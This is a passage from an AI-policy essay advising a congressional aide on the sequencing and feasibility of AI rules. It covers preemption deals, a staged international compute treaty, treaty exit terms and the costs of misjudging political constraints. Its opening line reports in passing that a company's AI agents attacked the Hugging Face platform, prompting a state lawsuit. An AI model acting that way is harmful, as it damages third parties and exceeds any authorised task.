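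The law's role in enforcement is still unclear. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older statutes on unfair competition and nuisance. A state may thus have useful powers over AI that don't depend on an AI law, and the federal draft would have left generally applicable laws in place.

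### What Congress offered in exchange for preemption

Federal preemption is the clearest way for an interim measure to block a more ambitious one, because it can let a weak federal law bar states from passing stronger laws. Attempts at preemption also show that those who refuse an early offer can get better terms later.

In 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years with no federal safety rules in return. A compromise that would have shortened it to five years also failed. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

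The June 2026 offer was much better. The draft included audits and incident reports, and preempted only state laws that specifically regulate model development, though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought it did too little about advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again combined with overriding state laws. The three main bills of December would leave stronger state laws in place.

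Anyone who accepted the 2025 moratorium as the best available deal would have given up the state laws and received nothing in return. But Mythos did much to improve the later offers, and opponents of the moratorium could not have foreseen it.

A three-year freeze is a larger concession than it may sound. Three states enacted frontier laws less than two years after the veto of SB 1047, so the freeze would have covered that whole process with a year to spare. Bullock would accept federal audits and transparency rules that replaced only the equivalent state rules. The draft's wording was probably broader than that, because "specifically regulating" has no settled meaning in preemption law.

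The order in which a bill's provisions take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology found that one frontier developer's blueprint for legislation specified preemption of state law in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk. Under a law like that, state protections could end on the day of signing, before an agency had developed federal ones. A drafter who has to concede preemption could make it start only when the federal rules take effect and end if the agency stops enforcing them.

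### An agreement on superintelligence in stages

International proposals need an even longer sequence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that some models had already passed, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

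Scher and colleagues accept that governments lacked the will to sign the proposed agreement, so they describe the steps states might take toward it. They call this sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | Main actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration, a promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, early chip tracking and research on verification |
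| 2 | Secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about important systems, and advance notice of large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiations on binding limits, with trials of methods to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | The full treaty takes effect |
| 5 | Research on AI alignment and preparation for the social effects of superintelligence |
| 6 | Development of superintelligence under safeguards |

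The early stages require little and are useful even if the later ones never happen. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles part of stage 2, but neither government has announced the disclosures or advance notice that would make that stage informative.

The sequence has no dates, and better algorithms would weaken the treaty's thresholds while governments worked through the early stages. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, close to the level below which the treaty requires no monitoring. The research restrictions would slow this decline, but only from stage 4.

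The plan orders its measures better once the treaty is in force. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level of compute in under three hours, while a cluster of 16 would take two years. Inspectors would therefore register the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest in the second year.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with an ambitious measure, a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, which independent national regulators would enforce. One critic objects that such independence is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to political leaders and local officials protect successful companies. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The critic suggests relying instead on competence and outside verification,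 as with the international inspections of China's civil nuclear sector.

The same critic objects to the timing, because China has less reason to comply as it learns to make its own chips instead of depending on foreign ones. *A Narrow Path* leaves the risk of defection to its second phase, when the moratorium already depends on states' cooperation. Rewards for compliance, such as access to chips and a share of the benefits from safe AI, would therefore have to be in the first agreement. This is also a good reason not to leave China's incentives to the end of a staged plan.

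### How an agreement should loosen or end

Governments and legislators may accept a strict limit more readily if they know how it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms covered states that wanted to leave early.

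Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit. An expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. Progress in safety research and social preparedness would be a more accurate test, but experts don't agree on how to measure it. A period without AI incidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and a lack of incidents under the limit wouldn't prove that development without it would be safe.

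The recommended agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement with no end date and reviews every three years. They would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and a departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

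Finke's terms would be easier for governments to sign, but also easier to escape. If the agreement ends by default after five years, a government that wants to resume racing only has to block a consensus to renew it. Five years is also a long time for the inspections to keep working, given how quickly the response window can shrink. A compromise would keep the five-year term but continue the limit automatically for two more years unless the parties agreed to lift it.

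The aide could add the same review requirement to the domestic cap. A senator who is unsure how dangerous AI is may vote for a limit that Congress must review in five years, though lobbyists could also plan around the review date.

### A drafter's checklist

For each step, the aide should write down what it makes easier, what it could rule out and which observable event would justify the next step. An interim law can easily become permanent if no such event is specified. These entries apply the checklist to the compute cap.

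| Step | What it makes easier | What it could foreclose | Trigger for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the cap in full | Introducing it within days of an incident | Nothing except other uses of staff time | Enough members say they would support some binding rule |
| Pass federal transparency and audit rules | Hiring experts, collecting incident reports and setting audit standards | Stronger state laws, if it preempts them; attention to AI, if members think the job is done | An audit finds a serious danger that no official has the power to stop |
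| Fund chip tracking and inspectors | Enforcing a cap or verifying a treaty | Some of China's reliance on American chips, if tracking pushes it towards its own | Inspectors can account for most large clusters in the United States |
| Require approval before release | Giving a regulator experience of refusing a model | Limits on training, if companies persuade Congress that approval is enough | A model causes serious harm before release |
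| Cap domestic training runs | Offering China a limit that American companies already obey | Some bargaining power, if China gets American restraint without giving anything in return | China lets inspectors count the chips at one site |

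## The cost of treating a constraint as fixed

Some of the triggers in that checklist may never occur. Until one does, the aide has to plan as if certain obstacles are fixed, and any of those assumptions could be wrong. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) uses "conservative realism" for the error of seeing limits that don't exist and "naive idealism" for the error of ignoring real ones.

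If the aide wrongly treats an obstacle as fixed, the sponsor loses a better option and may never find out, because nobody tries it. If the aide instead ignores a real obstacle, the sponsor may waste two years, provoke a backlash or pass a law that doesn't work.

### Pricing both errors

In the earlier example, the transparency law was worth 3.0 points, approval before release 4.0 and the international compute limit 1.8. If the aide decides that lobbying is fixed and rules out approval, the sponsor pursues the transparency law instead, which is worth 1.0 point less.

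If inspection trials and diplomacy could raise the limit's chance of adoption from 3 to 10 per cent, its value would rise from 1.8 to 6.0, a gain of 4.2 before subtracting the resources the work requires. The sponsor would gain only 2.0, because it could already expect 4.0 from approval. If the work also used up a session in which the sponsor could have pursued the transparency law, the sponsor would give up 3.0 to gain 2.0. It should then want someone else to do the work, such as a research institute or the State Department.

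The aide could also make the opposite mistake and put approval's chance at 20 per cent when it is really 5. Approval is then worth 0.05 × 20, or 1.0, and the sponsor gives up 2.0 by choosing it over the transparency law. The loss is the same if the 20 per cent is correct but the regulator has so few testers that the approval law removes 5 points of risk instead of 20.

| Mistake | What the sponsor pursues | Best choice | Loss |
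|---|---|---|---|
| Writing off approval when its chance is 20% | Transparency law, worth 3.0 | Approval, worth 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Holding the limit at 3% when work could raise it to 10% | Approval, worth 4.0 | The limit after that work, worth 6.0 | 2.0, less the cost of the work |
| Putting approval at 20% when its chance is 5% | Approval, worth 1.0 | Transparency law, worth 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, when a failed campaign also does 1 point of harm | Approval, worth 0.05 | Transparency law, worth 3.0 | 2.95 |

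An aide who can't tell whether approval has a 20 per cent or a 5 per cent chance should recommend it only if more than two-thirds confident in the higher figure. If failure would also do a point of harm, for example by making members wary of the next AI bill, the aide needs to be about 94 per cent confident. A small backlash therefore matters a lot when two options are close in value.

Ruling out an option does no harm if the sponsor would have rejected it anyway. After the earlier adjustments for stability and effort, the transparency law was worth 2.5 and approval 2.0, so a mistaken belief that approval could never pass wouldn't have changed the choice. The constraints most worth rechecking are those that exclude an option that might otherwise rank first.

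### How a forecast can make itself true

The coalition described earlier has a 30 per cent chance of passing a cap if it campaigns hard and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. Suppose it will campaign only if it believes its chance is at least 10 per cent. An adviser who forecasts 1 per cent will be right because the coalition will then do nothing, and one who forecasts 30 per cent will be right because it will campaign. Their track records therefore would not show which adviser was more useful. If the cap would remove 20 points of risk, following the lower forecast instead of the higher one forgoes an expected reduction of 0.29 × 20, or 5.8 points.

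Believing an optimistic forecast doesn't always make it come true. If the chance of success were 1 per cent with or without a campaign, a coalition that believed the optimist would campaign, almost certainly lose, and have reason to doubt the optimist. A failed attempt provides some evidence, but a mistaken belief that trying is pointless can last for years because it discourages the attempt that would test it.

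People may also stop thinking about an option once they have called it infeasible. Southwood argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that feasibility claims serve to settle which actions are worth deliberating about, while reasons for and against help people choose among those actions. On this view, if eliminating poverty is infeasible for us, it would be out of place even to decide *not* to eliminate it. Southwood describes the concept's purpose and doesn't measure how often people misuse it. But if the description is right, an aide who calls a cap infeasible removes it from the discussion before anyone has weighed its benefits.

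The aide can guard against this by asking advisers for numerical estimates of the chance of success with and without a serious campaign. The cap can then stay on the list with a low score.

### Duties to widen what is feasible

A low feasibility score isn't always a reason to give up. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill a parent's son unless the parent draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in one draw. The chance is 1 in 52, and it would be odd to say that the parent is able to do it, but the parent obviously ought to draw a card. The parent loses nothing by trying and might save the son's life. Gilabert therefore advises against turning probabilities into a yes or no at a fixed threshold.

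People can also have duties to change their circumstances so that a good outcome becomes easier to achieve, which Gilabert calls dynamic duties. Suppose someone can now reach either Q or S. S is better than Q, but the best outcome, R, can be reached only from Q. Anyone who looks only one step ahead will choose S and lose the chance of R. In Gilabert's example, a party leader, Celeste, could join an alliance with a less progressive party and win some reforms now, but that party's dominance would make deeper reforms very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If she stays out and builds up her own party, she may be able to lead an alliance after the next election.

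For the compute cap, S might be a transparency law that overrides state laws, and Q might be a year spent training inspectors, which would do little by itself to reduce risk. Gilabert doesn't claim that Q is always the better choice. The path through Q may violate people's rights or lead to a catastrophe, and Q may become permanent instead of leading to R. Gilabert suggests comparing whole paths by their expected value and counting these dangers against them.

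When nobody can estimate the probabilities and the stakes are extremely high, Gilabert thinks it may be appropriate to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule gives less guidance on AI than it seems to, because people disagree about which outcome is worst, with some fearing an uncontrollable AI system and others a government that controls everyone's access to computing.

Gilabert also argues that ignorance is itself a soft constraint, so there can be a duty to reduce it. For an AI cap, that could mean paying for a poll in which respondents are told the cap's downsides. Gilabert adds that people tend to confuse an aim with one design for achieving it. Many concluded from the failures of central planning that socialist ideals were dead, although other designs, such as market socialism, were still available. Similarly, if Congress voted down a numerical cap, an agency's power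 to limit the inputs to AI development might serve the same purpose.

A dynamic duty extends only as far as the agent's power to change the circumstances. The sponsor can help get money for inspectors, so might have a duty to try, but has very little influence over what the Chinese government wants.

### Reforms that strengthen their opponents

Trying to move a constraint can also make it harder to move later. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, explain how with a model of two periods. A government chooses a policy *x*₁ now. That policy affects how much power different groups will have later, *p*₂ = π(*x*₁), and the distribution of power then determines the later policy, *x*₂ = ξ(*p*₂). Total welfare is

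W₁(x₁) + W₂(ξ(π(x₁)))

Economists who ignore politics choose *x*₁ to maximize the first term. In general, that is the right choice only if today's policy doesn't shift power or if power doesn't affect tomorrow's policy.

In 1971, Ghana's overvalued currency was bad economic policy, but it transferred resources to city dwellers whose support the government needed. Faced with an economic crisis, Prime Minister Kofi Busia agreed with the International Monetary Fund to devalue the currency by 44 per cent. Riots followed, and two weeks after the announcement the army overthrew him and reversed the devaluation. A compute cap could fail for a similar reason, though less dramatically, if it took jobs or investment from the districts of legislators whose votes kept it in force.

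Russia's privatisation in the 1990s met its own goals but did damage afterwards. Reformers expected it to take politics out of the economy. In 1995 the government pledged its shares in twelve highly profitable companies as security for bank loans that it never meant to repay. The banks then bought shares in several of these companies at auctions that ignored or disqualified outside bids. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the resulting inequality helped turn the public against reform and contributed to the rise of Vladimir Putin. A government that gave today's leading AI companies permanent permits for large training runs would similarly risk creating a small, rich group with a strong interest in keeping the rules unchanged.

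Acemoglu and Robinson worry most about reforms that enrich already dominant groups or weaken the groups that hold them in check. For example, removing a trade union's power to raise wages may make the labour market more efficient, but unions have also helped create and defend democracy. In AI policy, state legislatures and attorneys general help hold companies in check. A mild federal law that removed these state powers could therefore do more political damage than a strict one that left them intact.

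Their argument thus doesn't support modest bills in general, and it also counts against some kinds of delay. They describe how the American financial industry grew as Congress and regulators loosened the rules on it. The industry's political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006, and it used its influence to win further deregulation and avoid new rules. The same could happen with AI companies if they become much richer before Congress regulates them.

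Each of these episodes had several causes. Acemoglu and Robinson call their examples mainly illustrative, and they don't recommend a blanket bias against policies that make economic sense. Their work gives the aide a reason to ask who would be stronger after a bill passed or failed, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

### The case for realism

Someone like Koonin, who doubts that restraint on AI can last, has a good reply to the idea of a duty to widen what is feasible. Almost any soft constraint could move eventually, so an office that treated none of them as fixed couldn't plan anything. Its staff have limited time, and its allies will stop helping if it keeps asking them to support bills that fail. As the 94 per cent figure showed, even modest harm from failure can justify a great deal of caution.

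Realists can add that events, rather than advocates, may change a constraint. Officials became more willing to regulate frontier AI in 2026 largely because of Mythos and the incidents that followed it. A group that spent 2025 campaigning for a strict cap might have achieved less than one that wrote a good draft and waited.

Both replies are good advice about what to attempt this year, but they don't justify forgetting the other options. The group that waited still needed the draft, and would not have written one if it had believed officials would never change their minds. Realists also need current evidence for their estimates, including estimates of what the president would sign.

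### Feasibility judgements from 2023 to 2026

The short history of AI policy includes mistakes in both directions.

| Date | Judgement | What followed | Assessment in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Developers could begin a six-month pause immediately | No leading developer announced a pause in response | Too hopeful |
| October 2023 | The president could require reports on large training runs without a new law | President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 | Right about adopting the rule, too hopeful about keeping it |
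| August 2024 | California could impose duties on developers before training | The governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed a narrower bill a year later | Too hopeful about the governor |
| 2025 | Governments had lost interest in AI safety | US officials took up the subject in spring 2026 | Right about 2025, wrong if extended to 2026 |
| 2025 | Congress could suspend state AI laws through a budget bill | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium | Too hopeful, this time on the industry's side |
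| 2025–2026 | Industry super PACs could end the careers of members who backed AI rules | Bores lost his primary, but most of the industry's bets in close November races failed | Probably too fearful |
| March 2026 | Tracking exported chips was "potentially infeasible" | Engineers demonstrated location checks, and tracking entered the text of the defence bill | Probably too pessimistic |
| November 2026 | A strong federal law was likely in early 2027 | Not yet known | Open |

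In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced a new AI company that July. The episode is good evidence that a public appeal was too weak to stop a race between companies. No government tried to impose the moratorium, so the episode provides little evidence about what a government could have done.

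The reporting rule fell because it depended on an executive order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required the reports regularly, but had not finalized it when Trump took office. A sponsor who had considered how likely the rule was to last until 2026 would have had more reason to seek a statute.

Interest in AI safety did fall in 2025. Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, but by 2025 the meeting had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone nevertheless thought interest might rise again within months. An adviser who treated the conditions of 2025 as permanent would have been unprepared for 2026.

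The fear of super PACs went largely untested for more than a year. On election day, Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) still described the midterms as the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. Even that test was limited, because only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Members who avoided AI bills for fear of those groups were therefore reacting mainly to what the groups might do.

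The last forecast in the table is Hashim's. The day after the election, Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president's veto is still an obstacle. If no law of the kind Hashim predicted has passed by the summer of 2027, this forecast will also have been too optimistic.

### Why remembered cases mislead

The cases in the table are not a random sample, so counting them can't show whether optimism or pessimism is the more common error. People remember reversals and forget dull predictions that came true. Fewer than 5 per cent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law, so an adviser who called every bill infeasible would have been right more than 95 per cent of the time without helping anyone choose between them. The table also leaves out proposals that everyone dismissed and nobody tried, which would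 include the worst cases of conservative realism.

Advocates who collect inspiring successes have the same problem. Suppose sixty campaigns each have a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. People will probably tell stories about that success for decades, but it is almost no evidence of a sixty-first campaign's chances.

Southwood and Wiens, in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”*, raise a deeper objection to such stories. They use the name "Appeal to History" for the argument that today's ambitious proposals may be feasible because people abolished slavery, which also once seemed impossible. Thomas Pogge, for example, cites a petition against slavery that 11,000 people in Manchester signed in 1787 as proof that a few thousand people can change the world.

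The argument assumes that whatever happened must have been feasible beforehand. Southwood and Wiens deny this, because some things happen by a fluke. Someone can draw the jack of hearts without ever having been able to draw it at will. They argue that the fact that abolition happened isn't enough to show that it was feasible, though they don't claim it was a fluke. In their view, anyone who uses history in this way needs to know why the attempt succeeded.

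The change in Washington in 2026 shows that officials' indifference could end, but not that advocates could have ended it in 2025 without Mythos. A single failed attempt doesn't prove that the goal was infeasible either, since the attempt may have been weak or unlucky. The aide would learn more from a complete list of attempts, including the boring ones, with each forecast written down before anyone knew the result.

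### Four things to write down

An office can keep a written list of what Guillery calls the facts held fixed. For each soft constraint on the list, the aide should record how long the office will treat it as fixed, the evidence for doing so, who gains from the assumption, and what event would lead the office to reconsider it.

The entry about who gains follows advice from Chatham House, whose recommendations on AI policy include labelling assumptions as assumptions and identifying the interests they serve. A company that opposes a cap benefits when legislators believe a cap can't pass, and a group that raises money to campaign for a treaty benefits when donors believe China can be persuaded. These interests don't make the beliefs false, and chipmakers probably do know more about chip tracking than anyone else. But if nearly all the evidence for an assumption comes from people who gain from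 it, the aide should look for another source.

These entries show how the list might look for the compute cap.

| Held fixed | Until | Evidence | Who gains from the assumption | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters won't accept a cap once they hear its costs | March 2027 | Support for Washington State's carbon fee fell during a campaign about costs; no known poll on a compute cap | Companies that would campaign against it | A poll that asks about a cap with and without a named cost |
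| CAISI can't hire enough testers to approve every frontier model | The next budget | Lorica's expectation that agencies will struggle to recruit | Outside auditors who would do the work for a fee | Money for higher salaries, or a successful round of hiring |
| Beijing won't admit inspectors | December 2027 | No reported commitment to inspections after two summits | Developers in both countries who don't want limits | An offer to let inspectors count the chips at one site |

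The entry on voters has the weakest evidence, a vote about carbon in a single state, but it is also the cheapest to check. A poll of 2,000 people would cost far less than two years of work on a milder bill that the sponsor didn't need to settle for. The aide should commission that poll before the office drops the cap based on this entry.
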